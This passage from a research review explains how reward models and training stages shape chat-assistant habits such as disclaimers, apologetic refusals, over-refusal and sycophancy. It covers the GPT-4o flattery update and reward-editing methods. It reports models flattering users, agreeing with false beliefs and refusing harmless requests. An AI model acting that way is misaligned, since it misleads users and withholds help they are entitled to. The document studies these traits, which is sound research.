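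A developer may also want disclaimers. If a company's written guidelines call for the assistant to stay neutral on politics, a judge model that checks replies against them may give higher scores to replies that explicitly state neutrality. The reward would then be the source of the disclaimer even if raters never liked it.

The evidence therefore does not prove that the reward causes stock disclaimers in general. The direct evidence covers one sentence on one topic in one reward model, and Wang and colleagues did not train a chat model on its scores. The next step would be to count several common disclaimers before and after reinforcement learning, then use double rewrites to remove them from replies on politics, medicine and law. Each topic needs a separate test because a medical disclaimer may prompt someone to see a doctor, while a statement of political neutrality may only delay the answer.

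### Apologies and refusals in preference data

Preference datasets differ on refusals, as the comparison of Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF showed. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface patterns that distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. A language model proposed patterns and wrote each as a short piece of code, such as a check for the word "sorry". The researchers kept a pattern only if it was significantly associated with the preferred or the rejected replies in one part of the data and again in another.

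In the safety section, replies with apologetic language had 25.5 times the odds of being preferred compared with replies without it. The odds ratio was 15.6 for replies that opened with an apology or refusal phrase. The paper's main text gives an odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals, but its appendix shows that this figure is for refusals of requests for personal information.

These figures describe the benchmark's labels, and the researchers did not test whether any reward model relies on apologies. Refusing is often the right response in a safety test, and refusals often contain apologies, so the association would exist even if the benchmark's creators did not care about apologies. Such an association may also have little effect on a model's predictions. In the same paper, sentiment words in film reviews had odds ratios averaging about 5, but removing them did not significantly change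 the predictions of the classifier that Ravuru and Srivastava tested.

The benchmark could still affect chat models indirectly. Developers who choose reward models by their benchmark results may select one that scores well partly because it favours apologies. Testing whether a reward model favours apologies would require pairs of refusals that differ only in the apology, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and "I can't help with that".

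Skywork-V2-8B also appears to give higher scores to more detailed refusals. Wang and colleagues tested refusals of requests for help with unethical behaviour and found that adding a short checklist for reporting the behaviour raised the score by 0.58 to 2.07 points. Adding a list of common mistakes that get people caught raised it by 0.12 to 1.87 points, although such a list could help someone avoid detection. As with the advice about mental health, the reward model may simply reward any addition to a curt refusal.

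### Refusals written into the reward

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI set the style of refusals deliberately. They had found that raters given vague instructions relied on their own preferences, which could make a model overcautious or judgmental. In one experiment, some raters favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

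The researchers first defined what kind of reply each request should get. Some harmful requests should get a hard refusal, meaning a brief apology and a statement that the model cannot help. Others, such as requests for methods of self-harm, should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges the user's feelings but still declines. The model should comply with harmless requests, including some that mention harmful material, such as requests to classify hateful messages.

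They then broke these instructions into propositions, which are statements about a reply that are either true or false. The propositions for refusals include:

- The reply contains a short apology.
- The reply states that the assistant cannot comply.
- The reply criticises the user's request or values.
- The reply does not follow logically from the conversation.
- The reply provides at least part of what the user asked for.

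Rules combine the propositions into ranks. When the model should give a hard refusal, refusing without judgmental language is ideal, a judgmental refusal is less good, and complying is unacceptable. When the model should comply, refusing is unacceptable.

A language model grades each proposition by estimating the probability that it is true. The researchers tuned the grading prompts on 518 replies they labelled by hand. The largest grader was right 93.6 per cent of the time and the smallest only 43.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing yes or no at random. The method therefore depends heavily on a capable grader.

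The total reward is:

total reward = r_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here r_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on how helpful replies are, with no unsafe requests in its data. Each φ is a feature of the reply, weighted by w, and is the probability either of one proposition or that the reply belongs to one of the ranks. The researchers used 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for requests the model should answer.

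They generated sets of replies whose correct order they already knew, then fitted the weights so that the total reward would reproduce that order. For a request that called for a hard refusal, a set could contain one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one reply with the forbidden content.

The example below uses invented numbers for a request that the model should refuse. The weights are +1.5 for refusing, +0.5 for apologising, −1.0 for judgmental language and −2.0 for complying.

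| Reply | Helpfulness score | Rule-based score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises and declines | 0.5 | +2.0 | 2.5 |
| Criticises the user and declines | 0.6 | +0.5 | 1.1 |
| Provides the harmful content | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

The helpfulness model alone would rank the harmful reply first, but the rules reverse the order. They also separate the two refusals, which have nearly the same helpfulness score.

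Mu and colleagues compared models on an F1 score, which combines safety with usefulness on harmless requests and is low if either is low.

| Training | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Rule-based rewards | 97.1 |
| Helpfulness only | 95.8 |
| Human feedback on safety | 91.7 |

Training on human feedback about safety gave a lower F1 score than training for helpfulness alone. The likely reason is over-refusal, since the researchers found that models trained with rule-based rewards were about as safe as those trained on human feedback but refused far fewer harmless requests. For comparison, a perfectly safe model that was useful on only 85 per cent of harmless requests would have an F1 score of about 92.

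This case is easier to trace than most because the researchers wrote down what the reward should favour. If a model trained this way apologises briefly when it refuses, the rule is an obvious source. But the helpfulness model might also raise or lower the score when a reply apologises, so an investigator would need to run paired rewrites on the total reward. The F1 comparison measures whether a model refuses the right requests, not how it words its refusals, so it supports a claim about over-refusal more directly than one about apologies.

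### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI later changed what it rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that focuses on the safety of the reply and relies less on guessing the user's intent. The reward penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity. It also gives credit for helpfulness, whether the reply answers the request directly or helps in another way, such as suggesting a safe alternative.

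A user who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix could be a worried parent or someone planning harm. A model trained only to comply or refuse has to respond based on which is more likely. A model trained with the newer reward can explain which products to keep apart and what to do after an accident, while leaving out instructions for producing a dangerous gas. A bare refusal would avoid the safety penalty but score low on helpfulness, so the reward favours the partial answer.

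OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained in this way, with its earlier model o3. GPT-5 was safer on requests that could have a harmless or harmful purpose, and its remaining failures were less severe. It was also substantially more helpful, because it replaced many refusals with safe alternatives and partial answers that left out the details someone could act on.

GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone cannot show that the reward caused the change. OpenAI reports similar results from controlled experiments, which are better evidence. But the method also changes the SFT stage, where the model learns to reason about the safety policy before it replies. Separating the effect of the reward from the effect of SFT would require applying the old and new rewards to the same SFT checkpoint.

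How a model refuses can also change without a change to its reward. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes adjusting a model's internal activity while it writes, so that it still refuses harmful requests but adds explanations and constructive alternatives. If a product's refusals become more helpful between releases, outsiders cannot assume the developer changed the reward.

Refusals are the habit in this section most clearly linked to a deliberate choice of reward. OpenAI specified how its models should refuse and built a reward from that specification, which led to fewer unnecessary refusals than training on human feedback. In another company's assistant, a stock apology or an unnecessary refusal could equally come from SFT examples or the system prompt.

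## Enthusiasm, flattery and agreement

An investigator should count enthusiasm, flattery and agreement separately, as with the different kinds of hedging, even though people often call all three sycophancy. If a user tells an assistant, "I've written an essay proving that the Earth is flat," the reply could be warm in tone, praise the essay, and agree that the Earth is flat. But the assistant could also correct the user in a friendly tone or confirm the mistake in a cold one.

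### How researchers measure each trait

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions. Their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), explains how they score it:

warmth = log P(reply after "The friend said") − log P(reply after "The stranger said")

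GPT-2, a small early language model, supplies the probabilities. The full score uses several such phrases. Counting exclamation marks, emoji and openings such as "Sure" is simpler but misses warmth expressed in plain words.

Whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it and for what. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, subtract the praise a user has earned from the praise a reply gives:

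excess praise = max(0, P − W), where W = α · σ(b₀ + b₁(V − E))

P adds up the strength of the praise in each sentence, and W is how much praise the user has earned. V is the quality of the user's contribution and E is the quality expected of that user, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The other symbols are constants fitted to human judgements. If a five-year-old and an engineer both solve a simple sum, V is 1 for both, but E is much lower for the child, so the child has earned more praise. Given one excessive and one acceptable reply, the score ranks them correctly about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a GPT-5.4 judge. But the researchers labelled most of the examples themselves, and two experienced teachers agreed only moderately with their labels.

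A researcher has to know what is true to measure agreement with a false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked models factual questions with and without a tentative wrong guess from the user. The guess cut accuracy by up to 27 per cent. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to moral and personal claims. They label each claim as valid, contested or wrong, and count agreement as inappropriate only if the model should have challenged the claim.

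Some studies also rate replies on a scale. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses one nine-point scale for agreement and another for flattery. Scores on separate scales may not be independent, however. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found a correlation of 0.40 between sycophancy and untruthfulness. One judge model gave both scores in a single call, so the correlation may partly reflect its overall assessment of each reply.

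### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

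OpenAI published two accounts of the update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it explains that the update was meant to improve the model's default personality and that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, published on 2 May, it says it had combined candidate improvements in how the model used feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the votes probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

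The example below uses invented numbers to show how a new signal can weaken an old one. Flattering replies score 0.4 points lower than others on the primary signal and 0.6 points higher on the votes. Before training, 30 per cent of replies are flattering. β is 0.2, and training reaches the optimum.

| Weight of primary signal | Weight of votes | Total reward for flattery | Share of flattering replies after training |
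|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | −0.40 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.20 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.10 | 41% |

In the second row, the total reward still penalises flattery, yet the finished model flatters almost three times as often as in the first. The total would again be −0.20, and the share 14 per cent, if flattery had no effect on the votes and the two signals had equal weights. A trait can therefore become more common between releases even when neither signal rewards it.

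OpenAI's tests before release did not reveal the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users, people seemed to like it. Such tests are partly based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so if votes favoured agreeable replies, the test would have had the same bias as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the results from users were positive.

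In its second account of ChatGPT's sycophancy, OpenAI wrote that each change in the update "may have played a part", and called this explanation an "early assessment". It added that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The rollback reversed all the changes at once, so OpenAI could not tell from it which ones mattered. The popular claim that thumbs-up data made ChatGPT sycophantic is less cautious. To test it, OpenAI would have to train the same update with and without that data, and neither account reports such a run.

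### Whether raters prefer agreement

The claim that preference data rewards agreement goes back largely to Sharma and colleagues. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply the rater chose. Its predictions were correct for 71.3 per cent of new pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The raters also favoured truthful replies.

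No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 56 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of 0.24. But with β = 0.1, training to the optimum on that difference would multiply the odds of the trait by 11.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and compared replies that agreed with replies that corrected the user. The reward model preferred the agreeing reply 95 per cent of the time. The comparison behind this widely quoted figure was uneven, because the corrections gave no explanation, while the agreeing replies were the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by a related reward model. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, though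 it still preferred the agreeing reply 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. One test gave the model a famous poem with the wrong poet's name and checked whether it repeated the error. This mistake became less common with best-of-N selection from an earlier Claude model, but more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The two experiments used different starting models and prompts, so the reward model alone does not determine whether the mistake becomes more or less common. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so the researchers concluded that pretraining and SFT probably contributed.

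The Meta study re-examined human choices using its labels for valid and invalid claims. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Claim in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
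| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement therefore occurs when the user is right. Chatbot Arena voters, however, favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims, such as a user's mistaken view of who was at fault in a quarrel. These figures compare different replies, so the agreeable ones may have been better in other ways.

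### A reward gap that changes sign between prompts

Shapira and colleagues, whose covariance formula predicts how training changes a trait, also measured how reward models score agreement. Each of their prompts contained either a user's wrong guess or a challenge to a correct answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 replies with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They scored all 128 with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

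The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Shapira and colleagues then used best-of-N on replies from a different model. A larger N made agreement more common on prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and rarer where they had scored lower. The score differences therefore predicted the change in a separate set of replies.

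The gap was negative on most prompts, so it would be wrong to say that these reward models generally prefer agreement. They usually prefer the correction. But agreement can still increase overall, because a trait changes most on prompts where the model already shows it about half the time. Suppose the gap is one point in either direction and β = 1:

| Prompts | Share of prompts | Agreement before training | Agreement after training |
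|---|---|---|---|
| Positive gap | 35% | 50% | 73% |
| Negative gap | 65% | 5% | 2% |
| All | 100% | 21% | 27% |

The model has low confidence in its answers on the first group of prompts and high confidence on the second, where it already agrees so rarely that the rate can't fall much. If agreement had started at 30 per cent in both groups, the overall rate would have fallen to 28 per cent. An investigator who averages the gap over all prompts could therefore predict the wrong direction of change in agreement. Shapira and colleagues found that a public model trained with PPO agreed with users more often than the SFT model it came from. This fits the first case, although that model's developers may have used a different reward.

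The positive gaps may not all reflect a preference for agreement. The researchers point out that the instruction to support the user may have produced a more encouraging style, which the reward models may favour. A small reward model may also fail to identify the right answer. An investigator could check this by removing the user's guess from the prompt and scoring the same answers again. If the wrong answer still scored higher, the cause would be a factual error rather than a preference for agreement. Some prompts have no right answer, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

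### Emoji, exclamation marks and "Sure"

The tests that showed Skywork-V2-8B's preference for lists on how-to questions also covered common signs of enthusiasm. The table gives the average change in score when a reply has the feature, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Feature | Mixed prompts | How-to prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji | −2.20 (±0.16) | −1.48 (±0.20) |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 (±0.10) | −0.64 (±0.18) |
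| Affirmative opening, such as "Sure" | −0.48 (±0.08) | −0.86 (±0.16) |

All six scores are negative. If each feature started in 20 per cent of replies and β were 1, training to the optimum on the scores for mixed prompts would reduce emoji to about 3 per cent, exclamation marks to 8 per cent and affirmative openings to 13 per cent. Training with this reward model alone should therefore make an assistant more restrained. Wang and colleagues note that other researchers tested an earlier reward model and found that it also penalised emoji and exclamation marks.

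The same reward model penalises a gushing tone but favours some kinds of flattery, such as sober compliments to the user's judgement. When users asked the chat model to affirm a conspiracy theory, replies scored higher if they said that staying vigilant showed responsible scepticism. A third of the sampled replies already did this, so training would have many examples to reinforce.

### Why user votes might reward agreement

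Unlike most preference labels, votes in ChatGPT and Chatbot Arena come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward becomes more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the reply that shares it. The large preference in Chatbot Arena for agreeing with invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, but across all claims the preference for agreement was slightly larger in HH-RLHF, whose raters were paid crowdworkers.

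Votes explain a gushing tone less convincingly, since Chatbot Arena voters in 2024 were almost indifferent to enthusiasm and compliments. Thumbs-up votes may differ, because each rates a single reply instead of comparing two. OpenAI could test this by comparing thumbs-up rates for replies that differ only in exclamation marks or compliments.

Judge models are another possible source, since they chose sycophantic rewrites far more often than people did in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what happens when such a judge supplies the reward. They asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria rewarded agreement anyway. Those for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

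The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on each set of criteria and, in separate runs, on criteria for the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was higher with the original criteria than with the opposite criteria for all 20 values. It averaged 39.9 per cent with the original criteria, 36.9 per cent with the opposites and 37.9 per cent with neutral criteria. The largest difference between original and opposite criteria was 6.0 points, for supportiveness. The average difference had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 and was still increasing when training stopped.

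Each run had a matched partner, so this is good evidence that changing the criteria changes how often a model agrees. However, the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce the effect. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

### Agreement that does not come from the reward

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) carried out the rate check on three open models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measuring sycophancy at every published stage of training. The table shows two of their three tests. In the first, the user describes their own views and asks the model to choose between two positions. In the second, the user disputes a correct answer, and the figure is how often the model abandons it.

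| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the user's opinion: SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Shares the user's opinion: OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Shares the user's opinion: Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Abandons a correct answer: SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Abandons a correct answer: OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
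| Abandons a correct answer: Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Across all three tests, the SFT models already scored at least 92 per cent as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest rise after SFT was in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, and most of it came later, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Agreement may have increased then because it accompanied something else that earned reward, as in the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues.

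These results do not rule out reward models as a cause of agreement. All three developers used DPO or a similar method for preference training, so none of the models learned from a separate reward model at that stage. The agreement in the SFT examples may also come from earlier rewards, as the goblins probably did.

A base model's tendency to agree needs another explanation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. When a prompt also contains a contrary claim from a seemingly reliable source, models more often side with the source. A model that had only learned to please the user should side with the user. On this account, pretraining could produce agreement without rewarding it, because predicting text requires a model to use the earlier text.

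Training for a warm tone can also increase agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the assistant's side of real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same, and used SFT to train five models on the rewrites. The warm models' error rates on factual and medical questions were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals', and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. Three of the models were also trained separately on cold, direct rewrites, and these versions did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause.

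A reward for warmth might therefore make a model more agreeable even if the reward model showed no preference for agreement in paired rewrites. This remains a conjecture because the experiment used SFT. The warm rewrites also included validating language, so the model may have learned some of the agreement directly from them. In the preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues report that a system prompt asking for warmth had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect in the two models tested.

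### Praise and agreement in assistants tested in 2026

Excess praise remains common, but mainly where there is no clear right answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues found it in 15.1 per cent of GPT-5.4's replies, 12.0 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, 29.0 per cent of Qwen3 30B's and 32.3 per cent of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. When users offered moral arguments, the rates were 53.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 41.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On chemistry questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was only 0.3 per cent. If a reward causes this praise, a paired rewrite test on chemistry or mathematics would probably miss the effect.

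Agreement varies even more between models. In the Meta study's test of 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent without added information about the user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7.0 points on average, with increases of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Many products add such profiles from memory, so an assistant can become more agreeable for a returning user without further training. Investigators should therefore switch memory off before comparing releases.

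### How far the reward explains each trait

**Warm tone.** SFT is a more plausible cause of a gushing assistant than a preference in the reward model. SFT on fewer than 4,000 rewritten messages made five models noticeably warmer, whereas the best direct measurements, on Skywork-V2-8B, found a preference against all three signs of enthusiasm. A developer may also have rewarded warmth deliberately, which outsiders cannot rule out for a closed model.

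The reward is a plausible source of a chat model's praise for users, but nobody has isolated its effect. The GPT-4o update is the strongest case, though OpenAI's account of it involves several changes at once. Among the tests on open reward models, only the result on conspiracy theories shows a preference for something close to praise. Nobody has yet run the simple experiment of adding and removing compliments in replies to moral arguments and creative work, where assistants praise most, and scoring both versions.

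Rewards can increase a model's agreement with false beliefs. The reward gap predicts the direction of change under best-of-N, and changing a judge's criteria changes how often the trained model agrees. But the evidence does not show that reward is the main source of this agreement. The gap favours agreement on only a minority of prompts, and in the open models that researchers have followed through training, most of the agreement was there before preference training began.

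## Changing the reward to confirm the cause and correct the trait

Even if a trait rose during reinforcement learning and paired rewrites show that the reward favours it, that preference may not have caused the rise. Retraining without the preference tests this directly, and it is also how a developer would correct the trait. But removing one preference often changes other traits.

### The ideal experiment

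In the fullest version of the retraining check, the investigator trains three copies from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts, random seeds, KL coefficient and number of steps. One copy trains on the original reward, one on the reward without the suspected preference, and one on a placebo reward with an equally large edit to an unrelated feature. The investigator needs to repeat all three with several seeds, because two runs on the same reward can produce different models.

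Suppose 30 per cent of replies contain lists before training, 60 per cent after training on the original reward or the placebo, and 38 per cent after training on the edited reward. Removing the preference for lists would then have prevented 22 points of the 30-point rise, or 73 per cent of it. The other eight points need another explanation, such as correct answers often containing lists.

Many of the experiments described so far added a preference to the reward instead of removing one. They show that a reward of that kind can produce the trait. Removing the preference from this particular reward shows whether that reward caused the trait.

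### Penalties and new preference pairs

The simplest way to edit the reward is to subtract points for the trait. This needs no access to the reward model's weights, and Shapira and colleagues derived such a penalty for agreement. But a penalty only offsets the preference, and the size needed can differ between prompts. Skywork-V2-8B gives lists an extra 2.30 points on how-to questions and 0.02 on mixed prompts. A flat penalty of 2.30 would cancel the preference on how-to questions but leave a net penalty of 2.28 on mixed prompts. With β = 1, training to the optimum would then cut lists on the mixed prompts from 30 to about 4 per cent.

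A developer can instead retrain the reward model on counterfactual pairs, in which the replies differ in the trait but the labels do not favour it. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with mixed results, and Leng and colleagues used a similar method for stated confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues that also trained a chat model on the corrected reward. The chat model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 37 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for a model trained on the uncorrected reward, and its replies were shorter. However, retraining can change any of a reward model's preferences, so a test of cause needs a control reward model retrained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

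### Removing a direction from the reward model's activations

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal activity, as in their experiment on hedged answers. Just before the model computes a score, it represents the prompt and reply as a list of numbers, h. The researchers collect these lists for pairs of replies that differ in the trait, such as a long and a short correct solution to the same problem. They then compute the difference of means:

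p = (average h with the trait − average h without it), scaled to length 1

The direction p points from short replies towards long ones. To remove it, they subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The dot product p · h measures how far h extends in the direction of p. Setting α to 1 removes that component of h completely, and smaller values remove some of it.

For example, suppose h has only two numbers and length is stored entirely in the first, so p = (1, 0). A long reply has h = (3, 2) and a short one has h = (1, 2). If the score is 0.4 times the first number plus the second, the long reply scores 3.2 and the short one 2.4. With α = 1, both become (0, 2) and score 2.0. With α = 0.5, they score 2.6 and 2.2, so the gap is halved.

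Real models rarely store a trait so separately from other traits. If the direction for length also encodes how thorough a reply is, the edit removes that information too.

### Editing the reward head

In most reward models, the last step is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. The weights, w, form the reward head. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change only these weights:

w′ = w − λ · (w · C)/(C · C) · C

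C is the direction in which h varies with the trait, and λ sets the strength of the edit. When the reward head is a plain weighted sum, the edit is the same operation as Fein and colleagues' projection, because removing a direction from h has the same effect on the score as removing it from w. The two methods then differ only in how they find the direction and choose the strength.

To find C, BiasReducer trains a network similar to a sparse autoencoder and assigns one of its features to each named trait, such as length, confidence or sycophancy. It uses measured differences between replies and controlled rewrites to tie each feature to its trait. C is the covariance between h and the feature's activity. BiasReducer sets the edit's strength to the value that changes scores most without reducing accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount. For a new set of replies, it ranks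 the traits by how strongly the scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores, then applies the edits for the top-ranked traits. Because the ranking relies partly on covariance, it can select a trait that merely accompanies good answers.

Combined edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5 to 60.8 per cent on RM-Bench-Hard, where the better reply has the plainer style. Two ways of retraining the reward model gained 4.2 and 2.0 points. But a reward model that had started penalizing attractive formatting would also do well on this test. Shinoda and colleagues report such a case, in which they subtracted the part of FsfairX's scores that length predicted. Its accuracy rose from 49.8 to 80.1 per cent on the hard pairs but fell from 88.4 to 59.6 per cent on the easy pairs, where the better reply is also the more stylish one.

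Liu and colleagues also trained two chat models with GRPO, once on the original scores of the reward model RM-Mistral-7B and once on the edited scores. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies.

| Chat model | Reward | Words per reply | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 274 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 331 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
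| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 285 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 301 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 318 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 291 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

This comes close to the ideal experiment. For Qwen3-4B, the edit prevented 46 of the 57 words of growth in reply length, so the reward model's preferences probably caused most of that growth. The Llama model's replies ended up shorter than before training, which suggests that the edited reward favoured shorter replies. But the comparison has no placebo edit, and it combines edits for several traits, so it cannot show which preference caused which change.

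Shinoda and colleagues' results show why an investigator should check an edit to a reward model before training on it. They find the neurons whose activity correlates most with features such as length or bold text, and fix each at its median value. When they ranked replies with an edited version of the reward model FsfairX and trained a Llama 3 assistant on the rankings, its replies averaged 2,345 characters, compared with 2,368 using the unedited model and 1,968 before training. But the edit had barely changed the reward model. Where the better reply was the shorter one, its accuracy rose only from 77.9 to 78.0 per cent. The similar reply lengths are therefore not good evidence that the preference for length hardly mattered.

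### Which preferences a linear edit can remove

Removing a single direction is a linear edit. Fein and colleagues found that it works for length, expressions of uncertainty and an answer's position in a list of options, but not for sycophancy or a preference for particular models' styles.

The length edit closed the gaps in accuracy between concise and padded solutions. It also worked on other kinds of text. On RewardBench 2, it reduced the correlation between length and score in the older DeBERTa model from 0.61 to 0.07. The position edit significantly reduced the differences between answer slots in three of the five reward models. The length and position edits each lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent, and the uncertainty edit left it unchanged.

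Removing a whole direction can also discard useful information. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour the label "confidence: high" more on questions they can answer correctly. For Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, full removal raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-V2-8B, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it at 0.35. The best amount to remove therefore has to be found separately for each reward model.

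To test for sycophancy, the researchers took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added an answer suggested by the user. The Allen AI model favoured the user's answer 58 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 99.6 per cent when it was right. For Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, the figures were 24 and 96 per cent. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other losses, probably because that direction also carries information the reward model needs. For model style, Fein and colleagues argue that the preference is entangled with content and has several sources that vary with the prompt, so no single direction could capture it.

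BiasReducer's lower sycophancy scores do not contradict this, because Liu and colleagues report how sycophantic the replies were overall, not whether the trained models also became less willing to agree with users who were right.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested what else changes when a developer corrects one trait. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork-V2-8B as the reward model and prompts from UltraFeedback. GRPO compared four replies to each prompt. The researchers subtracted a penalty for length from each score:

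total reward = reward model score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The modified reward subtracts λ points for every 100 tokens in a reply. If a 200-token reply scores 10 and a 150-token reply scores 8 before the deduction, the longer reply wins at λ = 0, the two tie at 2 at λ = 4, and the shorter one wins at λ = 8, with −4 against −6. The researchers trained four 600-step runs at each of these three values, changing only the random seed between runs.

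They then gave the models 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test with free-form answers, and asked for an answer to each and the probability that it was right. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and a test in which the user questions a correct answer.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per reply | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
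| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Calibration error, in points | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Abandons a correct answer | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Replies grew shorter, as intended, but at λ = 8 the model also became more confident and much less accurate. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72 to 65 per cent. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. The differences between λ = 0 and λ = 8 on these measures are statistically significant, but most of those at λ = 4 are too small to be sure of. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

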